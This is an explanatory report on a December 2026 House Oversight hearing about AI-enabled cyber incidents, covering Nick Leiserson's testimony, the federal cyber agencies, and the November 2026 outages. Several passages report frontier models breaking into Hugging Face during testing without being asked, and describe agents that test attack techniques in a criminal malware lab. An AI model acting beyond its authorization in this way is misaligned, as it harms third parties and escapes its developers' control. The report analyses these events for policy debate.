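# Nick Leiserson's testimony to House Oversight on AI-enabled cyber incidents, December 2, 2026

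## The hearing, the witness and the agencies involved

On December 2, 2026, Nick Leiserson, a former White House cybersecurity official, testified before two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee about AI-enabled cyber incidents. These are breaches or disruptions in which an AI system found the weakness, helped carry out the attack, or itself acted without authorization. Leiserson is president of the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank. In his statement, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he mainly argued that Congress must "shore up our institutions" and rally Americans to get through "the coming storm". He based this argument on three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage.

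### The terms

Suppose the program that a small water utility's operators use to log in from home accepts a blank password. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The program's maker writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects the utility only once someone there installs it, which may take weeks if the utility has no full-time computer staff. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

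The attacker could use an AI agent, which is an AI model that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. The agent can look for utilities that still run the old version and try the blank password on each. A person could always do this, but it took time and some skill. The strongest agents run on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and come from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

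The utility is critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking whose failure would seriously harm the country. It is also under-resourced, meaning it lacks the money or staff to defend itself. Many school districts and rural hospitals are in the same position.

Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the hearing followed six months in which frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others carried out a series of hacks. In many of those cases, no one had asked the agent to break into anything.

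### The hearing and its witnesses

The House Oversight Committee scheduled the hearing for 1 p.m. in the Rayburn House Office Building, according to its notice, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). Two of the committee's panels held it jointly. One covers cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation, and the other covers economic growth, energy policy and regulation. Nancy Mace, Republican of South Carolina, chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Shontel Brown, Democrat of Ohio, is its vice ranking member. Eric Burlison, Republican of Missouri, chairs the economic growth subcommittee, and Maxwell Frost of Florida is its ranking member, or lead minority-party member. At an earlier meeting on AI, Frost said he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails" in place, according to an article on Representative Dave Min's website.

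Three other witnesses appeared with Leiserson. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, a report for the privacy association IAPP, gives their posts:

- Sam Rubin is senior vice president of consulting and threat intelligence at Unit 42, the part of the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates breaches. He argued for wider use of AI in defense.
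- Neil Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator. He wants agencies to use the laws they already have.
- Morgan Plummer is vice president of policy design and delivery at Americans for Responsible Innovation, also a nonprofit. He wants mandatory safeguards for frontier developers.

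Leiserson's emphasis fell on the government itself, which he said "needs to stand in" for organizations that cannot cope with attacks alone.

A witness at a House hearing files a written statement with the committee beforehand, which contains the full argument and becomes part of the record. At the hearing, the witness summarizes the statement, usually in five minutes, and members then take turns asking questions on subjects they choose. Representative Shontel Brown, for instance, called for answers about President Trump and the chipmaker Nvidia as well as for stronger federal oversight of AI, according to her office's *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026). White was reporting on the hearing itself, so a remark by Leiserson in that account may be an answer to a member and might not appear in the written statement.

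### From Langevin's office to the White House

Leiserson has a computer science degree from Brown University but has spent most of his working life in and around Congress. In 2010 he became a staff assistant to James Langevin, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island. Langevin's office released a cybersecurity bill, the Executive Cyberspace Coordination Act, on Leiserson's fourth day, according to his old department's news page (Brown CS, 2023). Leiserson stayed for more than a decade, rose to chief of staff, and was the staff lead for the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus.

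His most consequential work in that period was with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to design a national strategy against major cyberattacks. Lawfare's profile *Nick Leiserson* describes him as Langevin's liaison to the commission. He also ran the strategy for getting its proposals through the House, and Congress enacted more than two dozen of them within nine months of the commission's report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Nicholas Leiserson*.

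One of those proposals was for a National Cyber Director. Congress adopted it through the annual defense authorization act, and the Office of the National Cyber Director started in 2021, as HSToday recounts in *Trump Nominates Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director*. Leiserson was one of its first employees. As deputy chief of staff, he handled hiring and budgets and wrote internal policies for the first new component of the Executive Office of the President in three decades. The office grew to more than 80 people in two years. In late 2022, it announced his promotion to Assistant National Cyber Director for Cyber Policy and Programs, under the first director, Chris Inglis.

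In that job he led policy on critical infrastructure, cyber insurance and software liability, which concerns when software makers should pay for harm caused by flaws in their products. He also worked on regulatory harmonization, or getting agencies to stop imposing overlapping or conflicting security rules on the same company. He led the creation of the implementation plan for the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy.

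In his 2023 interview with Brown CS, before the current generation of AI models existed, Leiserson wanted technology makers and sellers to take more responsibility for security and ordinary users to carry less. "Security needs to be the default choice," he said. He complained about programmers who ship code with a known vulnerability because nobody is using that part of it yet.

In spring 2025, IST announced that it had hired Leiserson as senior vice president for policy (*Cyber policy experts join IST's Future of Digital Security team*, 2025). He also sits on the board of advisors of a cyber center at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another think tank, according to his FDD profile, *Nicholas Leiserson*.

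Leiserson's record shows expertise, but it also gives him a stake in what he recommends. The cyber institutions he asks Congress to strengthen include one he helped create and staff. He knows from the inside what such an office can do, but he is less likely than an outsider to conclude that it was the wrong design.

### CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director

Two federal bodies recur throughout the debate, and their jobs are easy to confuse.

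The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the lead US civilian agency for cyber defense. It helps other civilian agencies protect their networks, warns the public about vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and gives advice and technical help to the companies and local governments that run critical infrastructure. Most of this help is voluntary, and CISA has no general power to make a hospital, for example, install an urgent patch. But the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to write rules on which incidents companies must report. CISA has had no confirmed director in President Trump's second term, and a second nominee now awaits Senate confirmation, as Geller (2026) reported in *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA*.

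The Office of the National Cyber Director is much smaller and sits inside the White House. The White House described its director as the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy in *U.S. Senate Confirms Sean Cairncross as the National Cyber Director* (2025). The office also works with departments and agencies to carry out the national strategy. Leiserson explained to Brown CS why this coordination is needed. Criminals have repeatedly attacked hospitals, for example, yet only a tiny fraction of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, one of the agencies involved, works on security. Private companies also own much of what the country depends on, so policy has to combine regulation and persuasion.

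CISA does the daily work of defense, and the national cyber director's office tries to coordinate the whole government. Whether it succeeds in doing this for AI is open to doubt. An article in Lawfare argued that the office did not clearly lead the administration's response to Mythos, a frontier model from Anthropic, and asked whether the office's structure suits risks that involve so many agencies. In November 2026, Trump picked Kirsten Davies, chief information officer at the Department of War, as the new director, according to SecurityWeek's *President Trump Taps Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026).

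### IST and its funders

IST was founded in 2017 and has offices in Oakland, California, and Washington. It brings together engineers, companies and officials to develop policy proposals on subjects ranging from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, to the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. On September 10, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced two new centers, one for strategic stability and one for cybersecurity, the latter led by Leiserson.

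The cyber center's stated aim is to change the incentives that leave technology open to attack. Much of its work concerns under-resourced organizations, which were also Leiserson's concern at the hearing. UnDisruptable27 helps water systems and hospitals withstand attacks. The K-12 Cyber Defense Coalition brings together 13 organizations that work to protect schools. The newest project, the Fragile Foundations Sprint, looks for ways to limit the threat that AI systems pose to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

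Foundations and companies have funded IST's cybersecurity work. The institute reported in *IST announces new partners, funding to advance the Future of Digital Security* (2023) that Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of craigslist's founder, and the Hewlett Foundation each gave $1 million for 2023. Newmark's foundation renewed its support in July 2025, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2025), and Newmark endorsed the new center at its launch. The Ransomware Task Force, an older IST project that the center builds on, has also had corporate backers. The Institute for Security and Technology named Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Bank of America, Mastercard and Palo Alto Networks among its supporters for 2024. Palo Alto Networks employs Sam Rubin, who testified beside Leiserson.

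House rules require a witness from outside government to disclose federal grants and foreign-government payments related to the subject of the hearing, but not corporate donors, so these ties are worth knowing. They do not suggest an obvious bias. Security companies may gain when Congress takes cyber risk seriously, but mandatory incident reporting would probably put new duties on some donors, including banks.

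### What the subcommittees can do, and who takes over in January

An oversight subcommittee can investigate by questioning witnesses, asking agencies and companies for documents, and publishing what it finds. The Oversight Committee can back those requests with subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over records. The subcommittee cannot order CISA to finish a rule, and it cannot fund the agency, which is the job of the appropriations committees. Oversight also doesn't write most of the laws that came up on December 2. Bills on CISA generally go to the House Homeland Security Committee, and bills on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US criminal law against unauthorized access to computers, go to Judiciary. Homeland Security has scheduled its own hearing, *Not If, But When*, for December 10, with four different witnesses, on AI and the country's readiness for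 a major incident.

Leiserson was therefore speaking to members who could publicize his recommendations but could not enact most of them. The Republican majority also had only a month left. Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections, and from January 2027 they will have the power to issue subpoenas and choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and which bills to take up. Johnson reported that Democrats at the hearing promised to investigate AI companies and place new regulatory limits on them, while Republicans first wanted to know where existing law falls short.

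The lawmakers with the most influence over CISA will sit on other committees. In *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, Starks (2026) expected Bennie Thompson of Mississippi to chair House Homeland Security and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to chair its Senate counterpart. Both told Starks they want to rebuild CISA after its staff cuts. Thompson also promised better support for "under-resourced sectors, especially water", which is close to Leiserson's theme.

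Before then, the outgoing Congress faces a December 11 deadline, when stopgap funding for the Department of Homeland Security runs out and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expires. The act protects companies that share data about threats, and both parties and industry want a long renewal. According to Starks, the biggest obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee. Paul will lose the chair in January, but he has stalled cybersecurity bills while in the minority before. Leiserson told Starks that where Paul goes next could decide what passes.

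## Leiserson's argument and his recommendations to Congress

Leiserson argued that AI has made cyber risk much worse, that many organizations and the public institutions that support them are too weak to cope, and that Congress has to lead in fixing these problems. He wrote that the country needs leadership from Congress "more than any time in my career." The full written statement was not available, so this account relies on IST's summary and press reports of the hearing, and it may omit recommendations he made.

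### Has AI changed the threat?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes something closer to an acceleration of existing risks than the "new era" of risk in Leiserson's subtitle. In *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, GAO found that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. Attackers can write more convincing fraudulent messages, aim more precisely and work faster. GAO also noted a trend toward AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

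In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, several commercial AI services let an attacker with little skill run a widespread attack using passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The compromised devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An ordinary precaution would probably have stopped most of the attack.

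The other example is harder to defend against with ordinary precautions. In June, investigators learned of an attacker who had built a malware laboratory. AI agents searched security research for new attack techniques, tried them against different security products in test environments, and reported the results. Skilled criminals have long tested their code against security products, but here agents did much of the work.

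A change of scale may be enough to support Leiserson's argument. A small water utility with a blank password may have escaped attack mainly because no competent attacker thought it worth a day's work. If an AI agent can do that work for a few dollars, the utility loses this protection even though its systems have not changed.

GAO's account fits less well with the incidents in which frontier models broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are a change in kind, but they might call for a different remedy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the subcommittees that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Johnson reported that Chilson and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have also said that developers deliberately lowered their safeguards during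 testing. If they are right, more careful testing at a handful of companies could prevent many of these incidents at less cost than rebuilding federal agencies, though it would not stop criminals from deliberately using similar models for attacks.

Leiserson's own evidence is also limited, because three incidents and an outage can illustrate a danger but can't establish how common it is or how fast it is growing. The outage is weak evidence about AI, since an outage need not involve an attacker, though it is good evidence that the country depends on fragile technology. To test his forecast of a "coming storm", officials would need regular reports of incidents across the economy, which Leiserson complains they don't get. His case for better reporting is therefore stronger than his forecast, because it holds even if the forecast is wrong.

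### Why present defenses may not be enough

AI also helps defenders. GAO found that they use it to analyze network traffic, scan for newly known vulnerabilities and find flaws in source code before attackers do. If both sides gain, the weak won't necessarily end up worse off.

But someone has to buy these tools, run them and act on what they find. According to White, Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks told the subcommittees that security teams face too much data, moving too fast, for people to handle alone, and that too few organizations have adopted AI-based defense. Rubin's employer sells such products, but his point about adoption supports Leiserson's. A large bank can use AI in a security center it already staffs, while a rural hospital without such a center gets little from the same software. AI could strengthen defenders on average and still leave under-resourced organizations further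 behind.

Organizations also have to fix the flaws that are found. After a House hearing in November, Geller (2026) reported in *‘What the hell is going on?’* that as AI finds more serious vulnerabilities, businesses will struggle to upgrade aging computer systems that weren't designed for modern threats. For an organization with old equipment and no money to replace it, a longer list of known flaws may mostly help attackers.

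Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported the view of calmer experts that language models pose real risks, but that people can test for these risks and largely control them through established security and policy choices. GAO's February case supports this view. But familiar measures only work where someone applies them, and Leiserson is concerned with organizations that can't. The two views of the danger are compatible, though they may lead to different spending priorities. If the calmer experts are right, federal money is probably best spent on multi-factor authentication, patches and replacement equipment for thousands of small organizations before anything specific to AI.

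Leiserson also worries about public institutions, and events at two federal cyber bodies in the weeks before he testified gave that worry some support. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, would temporarily run the Office of the National Cyber Director, on top of his intelligence and AI duties, while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation. The arrangement might make coordination easier for a time, since one person would oversee intelligence, AI and cyber, but it also gives a part-time head to a small office whose main job is coordination.

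Michael LoSapio, an executive at the data company Palantir, is the nominee for CISA director. Geller (2026) reported on November 19, in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, that LoSapio avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities. Nominees often avoid such questions, so this is weak evidence of what he would do. But senators had to weigh his nomination without knowing whether he wants a larger or smaller agency.

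### Why Congress, and not the White House or industry?

This is Leiserson's most contestable claim. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the coordinating role to the executive branch. It calls on every business that uses software to strengthen its defenses soon, ideally within a few months. CSIS wants the executive branch to spend that time working with companies to find, rank and patch vulnerabilities, and serving as a clearinghouse for priorities and guidance. A June 2026 executive order began this work. CSIS also sees a role for Congress, but a new law would be unlikely to pass and take effect within a few months.

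Representative Eric Burlison raised a related objection at the hearing, asking how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed entirely by then. The history of CIRCIA suggests that the process can take even longer. Congress passed that law in 2022, and Leiserson was still asking for its implementation in December 2026.

Yet CIRCIA is a poor argument for leaving Congress out, because Congress did act and the delay came later, while CISA was turning the law into rules. Another statute could stall the same way unless the agency has the staff and direction to carry it out, which is a reason to strengthen institutions first. Burlison's worry about obsolescence also applies less to reporting than to technical rules for AI models, since a hospital that loses its patient records can report the loss whatever software the attacker used.

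Congress has also moved faster than Burlison acknowledged. It enacted more than two dozen of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's proposals within a year of the commission's report. But the commission had spent time preparing those proposals and had sitting members of Congress to promote them. Leiserson's call for leadership does not yet have comparable preparation or congressional backing.

Representative Nancy Mace suggested instead that private organizations may need to lead efforts to strengthen safeguards. That is plausible for software makers and large companies, which know their own systems best and can pay for protection, but much less so for the organizations Leiserson had in mind, which lack the means.

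Unlike the White House or industry, Congress can appropriate money, create lasting legal duties and, through the Senate, confirm the people who run the agencies. It alone can also restore funding over a president's objections to CISA, which around 1,000 workers have left under the current administration. Leiserson's claim is therefore persuasive if leadership means deciding how strong the institutions will be. CSIS has the better case if it means directing the response to attacks over the next few months, because only the executive branch has the staff and daily contact with companies to do that.

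Republicans on the committee accept part of this. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full Oversight Committee, put out a release the next day. Its headline, carried in Targeted News Service's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2026), was that the federal government "must adapt" to AI-enabled incidents. That does not commit Comer to more money or new laws, because agencies could adapt by using the powers they already have, as Burlison and Chilson prefer.

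### What Leiserson asked for

In his written statement, Leiserson asked Congress to strengthen the country's institutions and rally Americans, according to IST's summary. White's account of his spoken remarks includes two more requests, on incident reporting and on help for organizations that can't defend themselves.

**Strengthen the institutions.** The summary does not name the institutions or specify what they need. Depending on the weakness, the Senate would have to vote to fill top vacancies, or Congress would have to appropriate money to replace lost staff or pass a statute to grant new powers. More than two months before the hearing, three senior House Democrats proposed a bill to have CISA assess whether its workforce matches its duties, much as military branches do, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). The assessment would show Congress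 what the agency lacks, but Congress would still have to fund whatever is missing.

An earlier decision is due on December 11, when the 2015 information-sharing law expires. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew it for 10 years. Their request is separate from Leiserson's testimony, but the vote will be an early sign of whether Congress is ready to lead on this subject.

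Leiserson wants Congress to "marshal our fellow Americans". Unlike his other requests, this one needs no statute and little money. Federal agencies can compel only some owners of critical infrastructure to improve their security. Someone has to persuade the rest, along with the voters and customers who will pay for the improvements.

Members of Congress are fairly well placed to do the persuading. Every district has utilities, schools and hospitals, and a call from a member is likely to get a utility board's attention sooner than a CISA advisory. Members can also hold hearings and explain to the public why water bills have to rise to pay for replacing an old control system.

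The request is too vague. It is unclear from the summary whether Leiserson has in mind a campaign to fix the most exposed water systems by a certain date, which Congress could organize and later check, or a general appeal for vigilance, which would be easy to make but would probably change little.

**Carry out the reporting law and close the gaps.** Without CIRCIA, Leiserson said, security incidents at private companies "might be reported in some soda straw way" and not to the government, according to White. Officials who hear of incidents one at a time may miss a campaign against a whole industry. CISA would first have to finish its rules under the law. Congress can help through oversight and funding, and would need a new law only to extend the reporting duty to companies or incidents that CIRCIA leaves out.

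White writes that Leiserson "echoed" the calls for additional incident reporting. The best-known such call at the hearing came from Morgan Plummer, who wants frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their models to federal regulators. CIRCIA instead requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report what happened to them. Leiserson may well favor both, but his quoted remark supports only the reporting that CIRCIA requires.

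Leiserson said the government "needs to stand in" for organizations that can't cope. This implies doing at least part of their job, which goes beyond the advice and warnings that make up much of CISA's help today. The cost would depend on the form of help, since watching the networks of thousands of small utilities around the clock would cost far more than sending a team after a serious attack. Expanding services that CISA already offers would mainly need appropriations, while a program that took over routine defense might also need new legal authority. Representative Bennie Thompson's promise of better support for water and similar sectors is in line with this recommendation, though it is not yet a bill.

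The new Democratic majority will decide how far most of these recommendations go. Geller (2026) writes in *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress* that from January, Democrats will have many opportunities to examine federal programs and push new policies, on subjects from CISA to AI. President Trump can still veto their bills, so requests that need only hearings or pressure on CISA will be the easiest to fulfill.

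### How this compares with his earlier positions

In 2023, while still at the White House, Leiserson argued that technology makers should carry more of the burden of security and ordinary users less. At the hearing he applied the same principle, that the work should fall on those able to do it, but gave the government the role he had earlier stressed for software makers. The change makes sense if the danger is close. A small utility gets safer products only when it replaces its existing ones, which may take a decade or more, while a federal team could help it this year.

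His call to rally Americans is harder to reconcile with the 2023 position. If he is asking ordinary people to be more careful, he is returning some of the burden to them. The call is more consistent with that position if he means the people who own, run and pay for critical systems.

Leiserson's emphasis also shifted during 2026. In January he described continuity in the executive branch, speaking of a "legacy of non partisanship" in cyber policy, with "administrations building on their predecessors" (*congress aims for more active cybersecurity policy*, Medill on the Hill, Northwestern University's journalism school, 2026). This matches the Biden administration's account, in which its initiatives built on those of Trump's first term, which had in turn built on Obama's. By December Leiserson was asking Congress to lead, with an urgency he said was greater than at any other time in his career.

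The January remark is consistent with the December one and may help explain why he thinks Congress could agree. Members of both parties can support a stronger CISA without settling their dispute over AI companies. But the tradition he praised depends on each administration keeping what it inherits, and the departures from CISA are a reason to doubt that custom alone will protect the agency. Funding and duties written into law would be harder for a later administration to undo.

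## The incidents and the outage he cited, and what makes an incident AI-enabled

In its summary of the testimony, IST did not name the three incidents and the outage that Leiserson cited, so it is unclear which events he meant or what lesson he drew from each.

Two episodes from 2026 are plausible candidates for the incidents and outage Leiserson cited: a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI developers' own models, and a run of outages in November. The summary does not tie him to either, so what follows should not be read as his evidence. Both are still good tests of what "AI-enabled" means. The House Oversight Committee used the phrase in the hearing's title but did not define it in the notice.

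### Four kinds of event

An AI-enabled cyber incident, as defined at the start, is a breach or disruption, so a flaw that nobody has exploited is a danger but not yet an incident.

GAO uses a different standard. It lists the malware laboratory from June among its examples of "AI-leveraged cyberattacks", although it describes no victim. The laboratory was preparation for incidents, but GAO's February case qualifies as an incident because the attacker got into other people's devices.

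Four kinds of event tend to run together in the debate:

- Attackers use AI. A person intends harm and has a model write fraudulent messages, choose targets or run parts of the attack.
- AI finds a flaw, and people then race to exploit it or patch it. The model may play no further part, and the person who ran it may be a defender.
- An AI agent acts without authorization during a test. Its developer gave it a task, and it broke into a system that nobody had asked it to attack.
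- A system fails and there is no attacker. A bad update or an overloaded old computer is enough.

The label "AI-enabled" most clearly fits attacks in which the attacker used AI, but even then it is hard to apply. Attack code often carries no sign of who or what wrote it, so any count will probably miss many cases. A very loose count would also include criminals who only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. A sensible threshold is whether AI changed what the attacker could do. In the February case it apparently did, since someone with little skill ran a widespread attack.

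### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and software. In mid-2026, frontier models broke into it while their developers were testing them. The breach was public by July 23, when *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covered the reaction in Congress.

Accounts differ on whose models took part. Johnson writes that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into the site. Baeza Garcia describes an OpenAI hack, and *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) calls it the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". OpenAI's involvement is better supported than Anthropic's.

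The breach meets the definition because AI agents entered a system without authorization. But "AI-caused" would describe it better than "AI-enabled," which implies that AI helped a person do something, and the developers apparently did not want to break into Hugging Face.

Even that might be too generous to the developers. Neil Chilson traced the breach to human decisions about how to set up and supervise the tests. Representative Maxwell Frost, who wants much more regulation than Chilson does, took a similar view of the facts. He said developers who leave gaps in their own systems have no excuse in calling their models "too strong or unpredictable to control". The two disagree about what the law should do about it.

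A chemical leak is a fair comparison up to a point. The chemical does the damage, but inspectors look first at the tank and the people who filled it. Poor containment explains how an agent could reach the outside world, but not why it then attacked someone else's system. Most test software left in an unlocked environment would not do this. An agent pursuing a goal may use any open route, including one its developers did not think of.

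Lawmakers mostly responded with proposals aimed at the models. The bill that Baeza Garcia described would let the government shut down or restrict risky ones. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill, according to Kelley. These measures apply to the companies that build frontier models, which makes sense because only those companies can prevent this kind of event at the source. If containment fails again, however, the burden falls on whoever the agent reaches next, which could be a school district rather than a technology company with its own engineers, like Hugging Face.

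### When AI finds the flaw

The label "AI-enabled" is harder to apply when AI only finds a vulnerability. Suppose researchers use an AI model to audit a program that many websites run on, and the model finds a critical flaw. The researchers tell the program's maker, who starts work on a patch.

Word of the flaw leaks before the patch is ready. The owners of several large sites fear that attackers will exploit it before they can fix it, so they limit access for a few days, but no one breaks in.

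Read literally, the definition of an AI-enabled cyber incident covers this outage, because there was a disruption and AI found the weakness behind it. But the sites imposed the disruption themselves as a precaution, and the audit was defensive work that succeeded. Counting such an episode alongside criminal attacks would make AI look more harmful than it was. Still, people lost access to sites they rely on, and a count that left the episode out would miss that harm.

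More strangely, the literal reading would count a breach as AI-enabled even if a criminal who has never used AI broke into a forgotten server four years later. If the server still ran the old version of the program, the breach would count because a model found the flaw, though by then the cause would be that nobody had patched the server for four years.

A better rule is to count AI's discovery of a flaw only when it drove the timing of the event. Under this rule, the disruption counts because the audit and the leak set off the rush, but the breach four years later does not. Intermediate cases require judgment, such as when an attacker uses the flaw three months after the patch against a hospital that has not had the staff to install it. In that case, it is probably best to record both AI discovery and slow patching as causes, because an official who sees only one will choose the wrong remedy.

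### The November outages

The outages began on Thursday, November 12, and most of the large ones came within six days. McMillan (2026) gave the sequence in the Wall Street Journal article *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*. Tangermann (2026) added details in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, for the technology site Futurism.

| Date | What failed | Effect |
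|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365 | More than 450 million users could not send or receive email |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) systems; Workday, which makes human-resources software | Air travel halted nationwide for hours; Workday went down |
| November 16 | Chase; United Airlines | Banking services disrupted; United lost tools it uses to communicate with pilots, and delayed and canceled flights |
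| November 17 | The National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for classified information; Apple | The network crashed; the App Store and Apple Pay went down |

The email outage lasted 19 hours, according to Journal coverage that McMillan cites. Tangermann writes that core Microsoft services, including Teams, were unavailable for days, so some functions may have come back later than email.

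Many people suspected an attack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters on November 17 that he had "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack". The next day, homeland security and intelligence leaders told the House Homeland Security Committee that routine maintenance and patching had caused the disruptions, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*.

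An account in the Washington Sun made the patching sound less routine. A congressional official told the Sun that AI models were finding "massive vulnerabilities", making immediate patching more urgent, and that organizations were pushing through more patches than their systems could handle. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports that the Sun relied on three anonymous sources. But the public explanation moved in the same direction. By November 24, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026) reported that officials blamed the outages on the push to fix vulnerabilities.

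The mechanism is plausible. A patch changes code that other programs depend on, sometimes in ways its makers do not know about. A careful organization tests the patch on a copy of its system, then installs it on a few machines before the rest. Under pressure, it shortens or skips these steps. It may also install several patches together, which makes it harder to identify and undo the one that caused a failure.

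Installing more patches raises the risk of a serious failure, even if each patch is no riskier than before. Suppose each patch has a 1% chance of breaking something important, independently of the others. An organization that installs 10 patches in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one serious failure. With 30 patches, the chance is about 26%. If hurried testing also doubles the risk of each patch to 2%, the chance reaches about 45%. These numbers are invented, but the tripling from 10 to 30 patches is based on a reported rise in the discovery of vulnerabilities. McAfee reported that Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, wrote on November 17 that AI had pushed discovery to three times the previous year's pace.

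Perlroth also wrote that the "mean time to exploit" a flaw had fallen to minus seven days. Analysts usually count this from the release of the patch, so the figure means that attackers were, on average, using flaws a week before a patch existed. She took this as a reason to patch faster, and it is, since each day of delay leaves a known hole open. But even an organization that installs every patch within an hour is exposed during the week before the release, so it also needs other protection, such as keeping vulnerable systems off the public internet or watching for intruders.

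Rushed patching probably does not explain every outage. According to the coverage McMillan cites, the FAA paused router installations after the flights stopped, which suggests that it suspected new network equipment. The same coverage attributes the trouble at Chase to a software bug, which could have come from a rushed patch or an ordinary update. Walker (2026) concluded in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages probably weren't connected, though the weaknesses they revealed might be. Grant and Hoffman-Andrews (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, point out in *Outage Chaos* that large outages are not new. After the first few made national news, reporters and the public may have noticed others that they would otherwise have ignored.

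The definition of an AI-enabled cyber incident should exclude these outages, even if AI discoveries prompted the patching, because the weakness that a model found is different from the weakness that brought the system down. For instance, a model might find a hole in an email server, which then fails because an old component cannot cope with the patch. In that case, no one has used the hole and no AI system has attacked anything, so AI is only an indirect cause of the failure. According to Tangermann's headline, AI caused the outages, but his article supports only the weaker claim that updates meant to keep out AI-assisted attackers triggered them.

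Leiserson seems to make a similar distinction, since IST's summary counts the outage separately from the three cyber incidents.

### Why an outage belongs in the argument

If an outage is not an AI-enabled incident, the best reason to include it in testimony about them is that it gives a rough minimum for the harm a skilled attacker could do. On November 12, hundreds of millions of people were without email for most of a day, even though Microsoft has vast resources and nobody was working against its engineers. Recovery from an attack would probably take longer, because the engineers would also have to find the intruder, make sure that no hidden access remained, and check that the backups were clean before using them.

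The outages also showed how much the country depends on shared systems. On November 12, a school district that uses Microsoft for email could only wait. In *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (International Business Times, 2026), experts said this interconnection was dangerous, as was the speed at which AI can identify flaws. They warned that attacks also remained a threat.

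Despite the November failures, depending on a shared service has a security benefit. Microsoft patches its email service for every customer, including a district that has no one to install patches. An under-resourced organization that ran its own email server would avoid Microsoft's outages but would probably be easier to break into. The shared service is still the better choice for most such organizations, provided they have a way to work without it for a day or two, such as paper records at a hospital.

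It is also hard to tell an outage from an attack while it is happening. McMillan describes a "pressure cooker" in which people struggle to separate threats from the updates meant to stop them. A friend asked the chief information security officer at Salesforce, a large software company, whether she should change all her passwords. He told her to calm down and carry on, which was good advice if the officials were right. But an attacker could exploit a week like that one, because staff who have just seen five harmless failures may assume the sixth is harmless too.

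McMillan also reports that incident responders, the specialists companies hire after a breach, had so much work that they were turning away business. This may be the most important detail for Leiserson's case. Large companies often pay in advance for a responder's time. A small utility that first calls during a crisis will probably be turned away, and will then have few sources of help besides the government.

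Patching can also cause harm. Managers who watched hurried updates apparently bring down banks and airlines may wait longer before installing the next patch, and some delay may be right for a system that controls physical equipment. A small water utility often has no spare copy of its control system, so it has to test patches on the live one. Advice to "patch faster" is of limited use there unless someone also helps with testing and stands ready to reverse a patch that fails.

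### Does AI create new weaknesses or expose old ones?

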